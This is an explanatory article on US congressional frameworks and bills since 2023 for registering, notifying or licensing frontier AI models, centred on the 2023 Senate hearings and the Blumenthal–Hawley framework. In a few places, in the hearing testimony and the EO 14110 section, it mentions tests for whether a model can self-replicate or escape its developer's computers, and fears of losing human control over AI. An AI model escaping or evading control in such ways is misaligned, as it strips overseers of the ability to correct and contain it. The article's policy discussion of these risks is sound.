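# Registration of Frontier AI Models in US Congressional Frameworks and Bills Since 2023

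## What registration, notification and licensing mean, and how a bill becomes law

Since 2023, members of the United States Congress have repeatedly proposed federal requirements for companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence models. Some proposals would require a company to put itself and its models on a government list. Others would require it to notify a federal agency before a large training run, give the agency a finished model for testing, or get permission before training or releasing one. Congress had enacted none of these proposals by early December 2026.

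A developer trains an AI model by running a very large body of text and other data through a mathematical function and adjusting the function's internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. These billions or trillions of numbers are the model's weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware has the model, so a theft or leak can matter as much as an official launch. For example, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers who applied, but within a week users had posted them on several websites (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, *Frontier AI Regulation*, 2023). Release, or deployment, means making a model available to others, either by selling access while keeping the weights private or by publishing the weights. Drafters often sort models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. A common threshold is 10^26, a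 one followed by 26 zeros, which a data center sustaining 10^19 operations a second would take about 116 days to reach. Developers can estimate this number before training starts, when they may not yet know what the model will be able to do.

### One test for five duties

*The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a Stanford policy brief by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2023), defines registration as a duty to give regulators information about a system, possibly backed by a ban on unregistered models. It defines licensing as a duty to apply for and receive government approval before acting. In practice, people use the words more loosely. In AGORA's copy of the *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), an outline by Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the sentence that would make developers "register" appears under a heading about a "licensing regime". The Stanford team's longer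 article, *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), lists that outline as an example of both registration and licensing, and adds in a note that regulators do not clearly distinguish the two.

A more dependable guide than the name is a single question: what may the developer do if the agency says nothing?

Larkspur, an invented company, plans to start training a model on March 1, finish at the end of June and release it on September 1. It sends the agency everything the law requires, on time, and never hears back.

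| Duty | What Larkspur must do | What it may do without an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Enter itself or its model, with stated information, on a government list | Train and release on schedule |
| Notification | Tell the agency of one event, such as the start of training, before or soon after it happens | Train and release on schedule, once any waiting period has run |
| Periodic reporting | Send fresh information at fixed intervals, say every quarter | Carry on; the agency has no decision to make |
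| Pre-deployment review | Hand over the model on July 1 for a government check, with 60 days for the agency to object | Release on September 1, because the 60 days have run out |
| Licensing | Apply for permission to train, to release, or both | Nothing that needs the license: no training on March 1, or a finished model that it cannot release |

A registration requirement remains one even when violations carry severe penalties. Under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, a person who agrees to act for a foreign government or other foreign principal must register with the Department of Justice within ten days and may not do the work unregistered. A willful violation can bring up to five years in prison. This is still registration, because the agent satisfies the duty by filing and does not need approval. The act also combines registration with notification, since registered agents must file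 supplementary statements every six months and tell the department when their details change.

A government can require a license to develop a model or only to release it. Anderljung and colleagues compare a license for release to drug approval, where a company may develop a product but may not sell it until it has passed testing. They think this might come too late for some models, because developers use models internally and try them out on small groups before any wide release, and thieves can take the weights at any time. A license for development would address these earlier risks, but the government would have to make its decision before the research takes place. As a precedent, they cite experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate before anyone may test them.

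The effect of an agency's silence matters in practice because understaffed agencies often don't respond. Guha and colleagues report that fewer than 1 percent of new AI PhDs go into government, and they estimate that a licensing system would take months, if not years, to set up, since it needs a dedicated agency, eligibility criteria and testing standards. If the agency is slow under registration, the government fails to use the information it has, but Larkspur can still release its model. Under licensing, the same delay keeps the model off the market. Supporters of licensing can answer that a license is meant to hold a model back until the agency has assessed it, where a mistake could cause large-scale harm. Anderljung and colleagues point out that the alternative, enforcement by a supervisor, punishes a violation only after it has happened.

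Pre-deployment review is the duty most easily turned into another by a small change of wording. American chemicals law has been through that change. Under the U.S. Code's *Manufacturing and processing notices* (2011), a company could not make a new chemical unless it had notified the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before. The agency could use the 90 days to demand tests or impose restrictions. *An abbreviated guide to the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety Act*, from the advocacy group Toxic-Free Future, explains that production could begin if the agency took no action. The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF, 2016) complained that the agency typically dropped its review of a chemical when it lacked information, and the maker went ahead. Congress amended the law in 2016. Since then, according to the EPA (2016), the agency must make an affirmative determination on each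 new chemical before it can go to market. Manufacturers still send a notice and the review period is still 90 days, but production can no longer begin just because the agency has not acted. A review of AI models could take either form, and a reader could not tell which from the bill's title.

### The registry proposals of 2023 and the hard cases

Two July 2023 proposals outlined a registry before senators took up the idea. In *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) proposed that developers confidentially report the size, training methods, training data and known capabilities of their largest models to a secure government office. The threshold for registration would be near or slightly above the capabilities of OpenAI's GPT-4, then the leading model, and it would be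 illegal to deploy or use an unregistered model above that threshold. They saw no need for other substantive duties at that point, but called registration an "important foundational step" if lawmakers later wanted licensing.

*Frontier AI Regulation*, whose 24 listed authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, distinguished more sharply between registration and licensing. Registration and reporting would show regulators what developers were building, and licensing would be one way to enforce safety standards. Anderljung and colleagues wanted to reserve licenses for the highest-risk activities. They warned that requiring them for 2023 models could burden developers out of proportion to the danger.

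The Carnegie proposal starts as registration but can turn into licensing. Larkspur may go ahead on the day it files, without waiting for approval. But Hadfield and colleagues also wanted "de-registration" as the minimum penalty for inadequate or deceptive filings. If the office de-registers Larkspur, the ban on unregistered models applies. Larkspur can file again, but if reinstatement is up to the office, the model stays out of use until the office acts. A registration that an agency can revoke therefore works as a license once it is revoked. Anderljung and colleagues note a similar power in securities law, where the Securities and Exchange Commission can revoke a company's registration, which in effect ends public trading in its stock.

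A power to refuse an entry has this effect from the start, but its importance depends on the grounds for refusal. An official who may return a form only because a field is blank can delay Larkspur by a day or two. If the official may also reject the form because the safety plan looks weak, they are making a licensing decision about whether the model can be on the market. Federal administrative law already defines licensing broadly. In the National Archives' text of the *Administrative Procedure Act*, the statute that governs how agencies make decisions, "license" covers a permit, certificate, approval, registration "or other form of permission", and "licensing" includes refusing and revoking one.

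The opposite case is a license in name only. A statute might order the agency to license everyone who submits a complete form, or treat every application as granted after 30 days without a reply. Under the second rule, Larkspur could apply in January, receive no reply and start training on March 1. Either rule would amount to registration, even if Congress called it licensing, unless the agency had some power to revoke the license.

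The test identifies who has the power to stop the work, but it doesn't measure the cost of complying, which depends on what the developer must file. A filing that needs no approval can still require so much testing and paperwork that only the richest companies can afford it. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* makes this point about disclosure rules, which it says operate as a licensing scheme or a ban when compliance is extremely expensive.

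### From outline to law

Several of the proposals never reached a stage where Congress could vote on them. A framework is a published outline of what a law should contain, without legal text. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework had five headings, and CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, noted at the time that, according to news reports, a bill was expected to follow. A discussion draft is written as a statute, and its sponsors circulate it for comment before anyone introduces it.

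The first formal step is introduction, which takes only one member of the House or the Senate. The bill receives a number, starting with "H.R." in the House or "S." in the Senate, and goes to the committee responsible for its subject, where most of the selection happens. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), committees receive far more bills than they can pursue, and the chair, always a member of the majority party, decides which ones get a hearing or a markup. A markup is a meeting at which members amend a bill and vote on sending it to the full chamber. A bill the chair doesn't choose usually goes no further and never gets a vote.

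In the House, a majority can then move a bill fairly quickly. The Senate has a fast route and a slow one. On the fast route, a senator asks for unanimous consent to take up the bill, and a single objection blocks the request. Senators often tell their leader in advance that they would object, which is called placing a hold. The slow route is cloture, a vote to limit debate. At least 16 senators must sign the motion, the vote comes two session days later, and it usually needs 60 of the 100 senators to succeed. The bill itself then needs only a simple majority, but opponents can block it before that stage, so a bill with 55 supporters may never reach a final vote.

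Both chambers must pass the same text before it goes to the president, who has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. Overriding a veto requires two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. The Congressional Research Service observes that because overrides are rare, Congress typically has to accommodate the president's position earlier in the process. President Trump's position on AI licensing was fairly clear by mid-2026. That June he issued an executive order that set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to share models with federal evaluators. According to a Hoover Institution essay, the order prohibits interpreting it as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance, meaning government approval before release.

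A bill can become law only during the two-year Congress in which a member introduced it. All unpassed bills from 2023 and 2024 expired when the 118th Congress ended on January 3, 2025. To revive a bill, a sponsor must reintroduce it under a new number, and it starts over in committee. The 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so bills still pending in early December 2026 had about a month left.

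## Calls for a licensing agency at Senate hearings, and the later retreat from them

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that companies like his should need a federal license for their most capable models. Two years later he told another Senate committee that a government approval process for AI would be "disastrous". Supporters and opponents of licensing made most of their main arguments at the 2023 hearing, before Congress had any licensing text to consider.

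Senator Blumenthal chaired that hearing, held on May 16, 2023 by the Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, and Senator Hawley was its senior Republican. Blumenthal opened by regretting that Congress had failed to act in time on social media, and said it now had the same choice to make about AI (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2024). The other witnesses were Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University, and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies coming before the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them" (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). All three witnesses wanted regulation but disagreed about what the government should regulate.

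### What the witnesses asked for

Altman's opening statement, in Hendrix, suggested licensing and testing requirements for developing and releasing models above a threshold of capabilities. He was more specific when Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three rules they would impose. Altman proposed full licensing, with a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the license. He also wanted safety standards, specific tests that a model must pass before release, and audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency. One test would check whether a model can copy itself and escape from its developer's computers.

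Senator Jon Ossoff asked Altman which models would need a license. Altman said the easiest threshold would be the amount of computation used in training, though the agency would have to adjust it over time, for instance lowering it as developers found more efficient algorithms. He said he would prefer a threshold based on what a model can do, and gave two impromptu examples: manipulating people's beliefs or behavior, and helping to create new biological agents. He also told Senator Mazie Hirono that the license was meant for systems approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that could do most kinds of intellectual work as well as people can, rather than for the models of 2023.

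Altman raised registration only in his written submissions. SiliconANGLE (2023) quotes his prepared testimony as proposing "a combination of licensing or registration requirements" above a threshold. In written answers to senators after the hearing, Altman (2023) supported "registration, disclosure, and licensing requirements" for future generations of the most capable models, and argued that disclosure would give policymakers the visibility they needed to design good rules. Because the prepared testimony said "or" and the later answer said "and", a register alone could have met the first request but not the second.

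Marcus wanted a safety review modeled on the Food and Drug Administration's, triggered by the number of people a product would reach. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, he accepts research and even releases to a million or ten million people, but objects to releasing a system to 100 million without outside review. To get a license, a developer would have to explain why the benefits outweighed the harms, and qualified outside scientists would check the explanation. An agency would then monitor the product and could recall it. Marcus told Durbin that the United States probably needed a cabinet-level organization for this, and he also favored an international agency. A trigger based on users suits a company that sells access and can limit how many people it admits, but it works poorly for published weights.

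IBM's Montgomery instead urged Congress to adopt what the company called precision regulation, which means rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself. The strictest requirements would apply to the riskiest uses. According to Hendrix, she said these would involve a clear definition of high-risk uses, disclosure to consumers that they are dealing with an AI system, and impact assessments that show how a system performs on tests for bias. When Senator Lindsey Graham pressed her on whether there should be a new agency, she replied, "I don't think so." On whether companies should need a license to produce such tools, she said, "some of them, potentially, yes."

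She conceded this under questioning and did not expand on it. When Senator Cory Booker later asked whether she could envision a specialized agency, she said she could, then returned to her theme that Congress should make sure it had the skills and resources to impose requirements on uses of AI. Neither IBM's proposals nor her answers included a register of models.

### The argument for licensing

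The senators who favored a license mostly argued by analogy. Graham pointed out that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Senator Peter Welch made the same comparison near the end of the hearing, and Altman called it "a great analogy". The underlying argument has three premises: models become more dangerous as they grow more capable, tests can find the danger before release, and the government can refuse a model that fails.

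The premise about growing danger was a forecast, and Altman did not claim that GPT-4, his company's leading model at the time, needed a license. He expected the need to come later but was unsure when. Marcus, asked about systems that improve themselves, said that much more self-improvement might arrive in two years or in twenty. Most of the harms discussed at the hearing were already present, though, including election misinformation, bad medical advice, invented accusations and voice cloning. Altman observed that the hearing had spent most of its time on current risks. A license for future models would not have addressed these harms, and he acknowledged that smaller models could still cause "great harm".

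In OpenAI's prepared statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) said that after developing GPT-4, the company spent more than six months evaluating and improving it before release. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, also made a preliminary assessment of whether the model could carry out certain autonomous actions. This is evidence that outsiders can test for a dangerous ability, but much weaker evidence that a model which passes is safe. Altman conceded that OpenAI cannot anticipate every abuse or failure, and gave this as a reason for releasing models gradually and learning from their use.

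Marcus added that a model may score well on a test from memory if its training data contain the test material, and outsiders did not know what GPT-4's training data contained. Researchers also lacked the tools to detect and label misinformation, so an agency could hardly set a pass mark for it. He also cited Auto-GPT, open-source software that let AI systems write code and use the internet with less supervision. An outside programmer built it a few weeks after OpenAI introduced plugins for ChatGPT. A test of the underlying model before its release could not have covered software that didn't yet exist. This supports combining review before release with a power of recall afterward, as Marcus proposed, rather than relying on a single approval.

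Blumenthal was sympathetic to an agency but worried about whether the government would be able to refuse a license. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, he warns that Congress could create ten new agencies and the companies would "run circles around them" unless the agencies had money and scientific expertise. Durbin pointed out that an American agency would have no authority over models built abroad. Altman replied that the United States had leverage through the supply chain for advanced chips and could use it to set standards that other countries would have to work with. He cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent. The chip argument is plausible for very large training runs, which need a lot of scarce hardware, but it gets weaker as developers learn to do more with less hardware. By Altman's account, the same trend would force the compute threshold down.

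### Capture, small developers and the regulation of uses

Hawley did not trust an agency to stay independent, saying that regulators "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate." Marcus also warned of capture, describing how the government could appear to act while little changed and paperwork that only large companies can afford kept small ones out. Their objection did not depend on OpenAI acting in bad faith, since a company can sincerely want safety rules and still gain from rules that its challengers struggle to meet.

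Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the rules he had proposed. Altman said that he loved his current job and offered to recommend qualified people. Kennedy had invited the offer, and there was nothing improper in it, but the exchange showed how easily an agency might begin to depend on the companies it licenses. When those companies have most of the expertise, the agency has to get its staff or its advice from them.

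Hawley proposed instead that Congress create a federal right of action for anyone harmed by generative AI, so that courts would do the work of an agency. Marcus objected that litigation can take a decade or more and that existing law has gaps. It has no settled way, for instance, to deal with billions of pieces of misinformation as a whole instead of one at a time. Hawley answered that the threat of a suit was itself powerful, and asked how IBM would like to be sued for $100 billion. Lawsuits avoid giving one office control over the whole industry, but they are a poor substitute for licensing in the case it is meant for, where the harm is so large that no company could pay for it.

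Marcus and Altman answered the objection about regulatory capture more directly by proposing outside review. Marcus wanted independent scientists to have access to systems before wide release, and Altman wanted outside audits. Publishing the reviewers' findings would make it harder for an agency to approve a bad model quietly, but only if someone other than the developer chooses the reviewers.

When Welch asked about the perils of an agency, Altman himself brought up the burden on small developers. He said that regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other companies in the lead, and that the threshold should leave room for startups, open-source projects and independent researchers. A high threshold removes the burden for developers below it, but a challenger about to cross it would still have to win a license to compete with companies that already had theirs.

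Booker raised the same worry in terms of corporate power. Altman told him that few companies would have the resources to train the leading models anyway, and that having fewer to watch had benefits as well as dangers. Marcus was less comfortable with this because he feared that a handful of companies would shape people's beliefs using data that outsiders could not inspect. Altman's answer makes licensing look less like the cause of concentration, but it also means that the agency would face a few very large applicants, and capture is most likely under those conditions.

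Montgomery's proposal to regulate uses avoided much of this because it did not require anyone to approve models. Existing agencies had said they could act within their own fields, and she did not want to slow them down while Congress designed a new one. She pointed out that a company that discriminates in hiring or lending is already responsible, even if it relied on an AI tool. Senator Chris Coons responded that existing regulators lacked resources and legal powers, and she agreed.

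Hirono raised a deeper difficulty with IBM's approach: the same model can write a joke or help with election fraud. Booker added that nobody yet knew all the highest-risk uses. IBM's approach is strongest where an identifiable business uses AI, because a regulator can tell a bank how to use a model and check whether it has complied, but someone trying to make a biological weapon will ignore the rule. Regulators can better address that danger through the model's developer, so Altman's two sample thresholds, manipulation and biological agents, are hard cases for IBM's approach.

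### From the 2023 series to "Winning the AI Race"

The subcommittee held two more hearings that year. On July 25 it heard Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, according to Hendrix's (2023) *Transcript*. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.*, introduced Anthropic as a company that tries to lead by example in safety research. Russell (2023), in *AI Regulation*, described the long-term problem as how people can forever keep power over entities that will eventually become more powerful than they are. This extends Altman's premise about growing danger well beyond misuse. Fear of losing control can support a license, a register or a testing rule, so it does not by itself settle which legal duty to impose.

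The subcommittee met on September 12 to discuss how Congress could legislate enforceable safeguards, focusing on the framework that Blumenthal and Hawley had released the week before, according to Conventus Law, a legal news site. The witnesses were Brad Smith, president of Microsoft; William Dally, chief scientist of the chip company NVIDIA; and Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University (Miller 2023, in *Transcript*).

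Altman did not testify in Congress again until May 8, 2025, when he appeared before the Senate Commerce Committee. The hearing's title, *Winning the AI Race* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2025), indicates how the subject had changed. Smith, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, and Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, appeared with him. *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could 'slow down' U.S.* (Goldman, 2025) reported that the lawmakers were largely friendly and that the main concern was competition with China.

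In a brief exchange recorded in a machine-made transcript on the site Coconote, the questioner asked Altman how harmful it would be to the race if America followed the European Union and created a "heavy-handed prior approval" process for AI. Altman replied that he thought it would be disastrous. The summary by Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* describes him as rejecting proposals that developers vet their own systems before release. That is broader than the question he answered, since a duty to test need not involve government approval.

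Altman was also less supportive of standards than he had been. Senator Maria Cantwell asked whether the industry needed standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025), Altman says, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." Su, Intrator and Smith all told her yes.

### Reversal or distinction

Altman's two appearances can be reconciled, since someone could want a license for the most dangerous models and still regard a European-style approval system for everything else as a disaster. The license he proposed in 2023 was for a few of the most capable models, while the 2025 question was about a heavy-handed process for AI in general. He had also told Welch in 2023 that an agency might slow American industry and let China move faster.

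But Altman did not draw that distinction when he answered. He made no exception for the most capable models, although his own 2023 plan was a form of prior approval. He had designed the plan for future systems, so it should have become more relevant after two years. Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) treated the answer as a change of position and noted that another party was now in power. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy analyst quoted in thezvi's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, also concluded that Altman had switched. They appear to be right about government approval before release, even allowing for the fact that Altman was giving a one-line reply to a leading question.

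Registration needs no prior approval, so the answer did not apply to it. The exchange also did not mention the register or the disclosure duty that Altman had supported in writing in 2023.

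## Registration as the first step to a license in the Blumenthal–Hawley framework

In September 2023, four months after Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency, Blumenthal and Hawley published an outline of their proposed law, the *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*. The copy from the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal has fewer than 600 words, and the part on licensing is one paragraph of five sentences.

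### The licensing paragraph

The senators call on Congress to require registration from companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as GPT-4, or models "used in high-risk situations", such as facial recognition. This combines the approach Altman had favored in May, based on what a model can do, with IBM's, based on where it is used. In both cases only the developer would have to register, so a police department that buys face-matching software would not.

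Companies would register with an "independent oversight body". Elsewhere in the framework the senators call this body "new", so they did not mean an existing agency, but they never explain what it would be independent of. It might have been a commission outside the cabinet departments, or just an office without ties to the AI industry. The paragraph ends by calling for strong conflict-of-interest rules for the staff, which address only industry ties and respond to the concern about regulatory capture that Hawley had raised in May. At the hearing on the framework on September 12, Blumenthal described a body that would draw on the rules of agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Brad Smith of Microsoft adds in the Senate Judiciary Committee's record that the FDA should remain responsible for approving new drugs.

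Under the second sentence, a company seeking a license would have to register information about its models and maintain four programs: risk management, testing before deployment, data governance, and adverse incident reporting. The senators do not list the information to be registered. Because a company has to keep such programs running, a license would have brought continuing duties as well as initial requirements.

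The body could also audit "companies seeking licenses". Taken literally, this covers only applicants, but the body could hardly confirm that the four programs were still running without auditing license holders too. The senators, both former state attorneys general, wanted the body to cooperate with other enforcers and suggested "considering" whether state attorneys general should share its enforcement powers. Finally, the body would monitor and report on technological developments and on economic effects such as changes in employment, which it could do with a register alone.

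The other four parts are broader. The part on legal accountability would let the oversight body and private plaintiffs hold AI companies liable for harms, and would deny the companies the protection of Section 230, which shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. The part on national security calls for export controls and sanctions to keep advanced models and hardware from China, Russia and other adversaries. The transparency part would require developers to disclose their models' training data, limitations, accuracy and safety to users, and the oversight body to run a public database of models and incidents. The last part would give consumers control over their personal data, require notice and human review when AI makes important decisions about them, and set strict limits on generative AI involving children.

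### Who or what would hold the license

Despite its heading, the framework's licensing paragraph directly requires companies only to register. Nothing in the framework forbids a company to train, sell or publish a model without a license, so readers cannot tell from the text what a developer may do if the agency never replies.

The most natural reading is that the license belongs to the developer, since the four conditions are programs that a company maintains and the audits are of companies. Blumenthal told the September hearing that the framework would establish a licensing regime "for companies that are engaged in high-risk AI development". News 12's *Sens. Blumenthal, Hawley work on bill to protect public* (2023) reported that AI companies would have to apply for licenses. WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023) took the proposal to mean that only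 companies with licenses could work on models like GPT-4.

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, thought that each model would need its own license. Its *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023) describes companies as the applicants but endorses "issuing licenses for advanced general-purpose AI models". It also suggests a fast-track form for models that clearly pose no catastrophic risk, which would have little use if a single license covered everything a company made. The requirement of testing before deployment fits this reading better than a company-wide license, because testing one model provides little information about the next.

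It is also possible that some companies would only have had to register. The companies "seeking licenses" might be fewer than those on the register, and a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, *Sens. Richard Bluementhal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework* (2023), mentions registration but no license. In *Oversight of AI* (2023), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, companies register with the body "and pursue a license". Requiring both steps seems closer to what the senators intended. In the *Senator Blumenthal Week In Review* (2023), a bulletin from his office, Blumenthal put "license requirements" first among the principles he called a solid starting point.

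At the hearing, Senator Jon Ossoff asked Smith, "Who is the licensed entity?" He wanted to know whether the license would be for training a model, selling access to it, or buying and deploying it. Smith replied that the answer might vary, but that it should mostly be a license to deploy. Ossoff then asked whether Microsoft would need a license to put a GPT model into an Office product, or whether the model would need one before its developer could offer it to Microsoft. Smith said the model would need the license, and compared this to the Federal Aviation Administration certifying a new Boeing plane before an airline can fly it. Smith was therefore describing licensed models, although Blumenthal had described licensed companies earlier that afternoon.

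Whether the license covered the developer or each model would have greatly affected how OpenAI could release a successor to GPT-4. With a developer's license, OpenAI would show once that it had the four programs. It could then release new models without another license, as long as it registered them and kept the programs going. If each model needed a license, OpenAI would have to apply and wait every time, and a bill would have to define when a modified model counts as a new one. Smith told Hawley that after a journalist got Microsoft's Bing chatbot to misbehave, the company fixed the problem the next day. A rule requiring the agency to review every such change would have delayed the repair. GPT-4 was already on the market. If registration were enough, OpenAI could file and keep offering it, but if a license were required, the framework leaves open whether OpenAI would have had to withdraw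 the model until it got one.

Facial recognition is harder because the duty depends on use. A company might sell a face-matching model for sorting family photographs, and a police department might later buy it to identify suspects. The model is the same, but the developer may now have to register because a customer is using it in a high-risk situation. Neither a license for the developer nor a license for the model could separate the two uses, so it would be more sensible to license the use itself. WIRED and Smith came closest to this, since both referred to licensing high-risk applications as well as advanced models.

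Woodrow Hartzog, the law professor at the hearing, opposed licensing facial recognition. He wanted to ban biometric surveillance in public spaces, and argued that procedural rules end up entrenching it. His objection is much stronger for facial recognition than for GPT-4, because a company could meet all four conditions for a license and still sell a product that works as intended but that he thinks nobody should have.

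### What a bill would have had to settle

A bill would first have had to define the models it covered. The framework names GPT-4 as an example but gives no measure of computation or ability. Ossoff asked whether the law should cover whichever models are most powerful at the time or all models above a fixed level. Smith called this a critical question and gave the example of an academic who builds an open-source model that does four things well instead of 10,000. The model uses fewer chips and less data, but somebody could use it to create the next virus to spread around the planet. A compute threshold would miss that model. The Center for AI Policy wanted thresholds that the oversight body could adjust, and pointed to "effective compute", a measure that counts better algorithms as extra computing power.

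CSET argued that, whatever the threshold, the government cannot properly license AI companies until it has defined the safety, responsibility and harm issues it wants them to address before deployment. CSET was open to licensing, and its executive director had told a House committee in June 2023 that the country might need a new organization to license AI software. As a starting point, CSET offered its work with the AI Incident Database, which catalogs cases of harm. Such a catalog helps more with harms that have already happened than with the future dangers Altman had cited as the reason for a license.

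It was also an open question when developers would need a license. Daniel Colson, who directed an institute for AI policy, praised "licensing requirements for training and deployment" in a statement quoted by The Fashion Law's *As Governments Focus on AI, U.S. Senators Introduce Bipartisan Framework* (2023). Smith suggested a lighter combination in which developers would notify an independent authority when a training run began and ended, but need a license only to deploy the model. William Dally of NVIDIA thought the government could effectively regulate only use and deployment. He said that the parameters of even very large models fit on a large USB drive, and that developers who cannot train a model in the United States will train it somewhere else. The framework also sets no waiting period or deadline for a decision.

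The framework's license conditions concern a company's programs rather than their results. A developer could test its model thoroughly, discover that it helps people design pathogens, and still meet the condition that it maintain a testing program. A bill would have had to state whether the oversight body could refuse a license because of such findings. The Center for AI Policy wanted the body to consider the developer's technical safeguards, information security, and analysis of dangerous abilities such as generating malware. The senators did not mention appeals. The Administrative Procedure Act would generally let a rejected applicant go to court, but that would not settle whether the company could release the model in the meantime.

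The framework sets no fine for operating without a license. Its accountability section would let the oversight body and private plaintiffs act when a model causes harm, but an unlicensed model may not have harmed anyone yet. The framework also proposes no budget for the body and no fees for applicants. Blumenthal told the hearing that an oversight body would need sufficient resources and the will to act, and cited the federal election regulator as an agency that had often been ineffective. Money might not have solved the problem of expertise. Anna Lenhart, a former head of an AI ethics initiative at IBM, told WIRED she was unsure how one body could have the technical and legal knowledge to oversee AI in fields as different as self-driving cars, health care and housing.

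The framework does not mention models with published weights. A developer that sells access to a model can switch it off if it loses its license, but it cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded. Ossoff asked how anyone could police a dangerous model once somebody had loaded it onto an offline device. Hartzog answered that there are limits to what the government can know, and that trying to track everything would require unprecedented surveillance. Smith said that Microsoft was trying to build safety controls into its data centers so that open-source models could run there without causing such harm, but these controls would not cover offline devices. A bill could have exempted published models, or required a license before publication, when the agency could still prevent the release. The second option would have put a heavy burden on academic and volunteer developers, and Axios'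 *Battle brewing over AI licensing* (2023) had reported in July that some people expected open-source models to be the first casualty of a licensing regime.

### Reception and the bill that did not follow

Smith's written testimony, excerpted in Microsoft's *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (2023), calls the framework "a strong and positive step". He told the hearing that licensing was indispensable in some high-risk scenarios but would not solve every problem. The Center for AI Policy, which believed that AI could pose catastrophic risks within three to ten years, urged Congress to prioritize passing the framework. Colson called it a major step in the right direction. The framework's vague wording probably made this agreement easier. The Center for AI Policy endorsed licenses for models, Colson for both training and deployment, and Smith mostly for deployment, so a bill would have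 disappointed at least one of them.

Kang (2023) predicted in *2 Senators Propose Bipartisan Framework for A.I. Laws* that the industry would resist the senators' framework, since IBM and Google had already argued against a new oversight office. IBM had told the White House in July that licensing would be "an enormous obstacle" for the many companies that build on one another's AI. Guha and colleagues warned that licensing could impede useful safety research by people with few resources. Techdirt's *Two Of The Absolute Worst Senators On Tech Policy Team Up* harshly criticized both sponsors' records on internet law. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican member of the subcommittee, praised his colleagues' knowledge but said that Congress was "not nearly ready" to write a well-designed bill. He expected small steps and suggested starting with a bill he had written with Senator Brian Schatz to tell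 consumers when AI had generated content and who owned the system.

Blumenthal told a Connecticut news outlet that he hoped to have a "detailed legislative proposal" ready for Congress by the end of 2023, according to the law firm blog Inside Privacy (2023). He gave the same date at the hearing, though he changed "we hope" to "I hope, at least." Kang also wrote that both senators planned to introduce bills based on the framework. No known licensing bill has been drawn directly from the framework. AGORA's copy, collected in September 2024, was still the original outline.

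Parts of the framework made it into separate bills. On the day of the hearing, Hawley joined Senators Amy Klobuchar, Chris Coons and Susan Collins in introducing a ban on deceptive AI-generated content in elections, one of the harms the framework had said Congress should prohibit. In July 2025 he and Blumenthal introduced a bill on AI companies' use of personal data, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). That autumn Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would give AI companies a duty of care toward their users. In the same week, according to Reason (2025), he and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Under that bill, according to ARI's *Sen Hawley introduces AI oversight legislation*, developers would have to submit information to the Department of Energy and could not deploy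 a new model until they had met its requirements. The bill would therefore give the work to an existing cabinet department instead of the new independent body in the framework.

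## Notice before training and a license before release in the 2024 Senate framework

In April 2024, Senator Mitt Romney and three colleagues proposed that developers notify the government before training their most capable models and get a license before releasing them. Some developers already had to report to the government under President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023. Because that requirement came from an executive order, it did not need a vote in Congress, and President Trump was able to end it in January 2025 with an order of his own.

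### The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110

Section 4.2 of the order (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to begin requiring reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or showed an intent to develop them. These are large general-purpose models that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Until the Commerce Department set its own conditions, the requirement covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

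A company had to report its current and planned training, who held the model weights, and how it protected the training and the weights from attackers. It also had to submit the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behavior. Until NIST issued guidance on testing, these were the results of any tests it had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication. Anyone who acquired, built or owned a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power.

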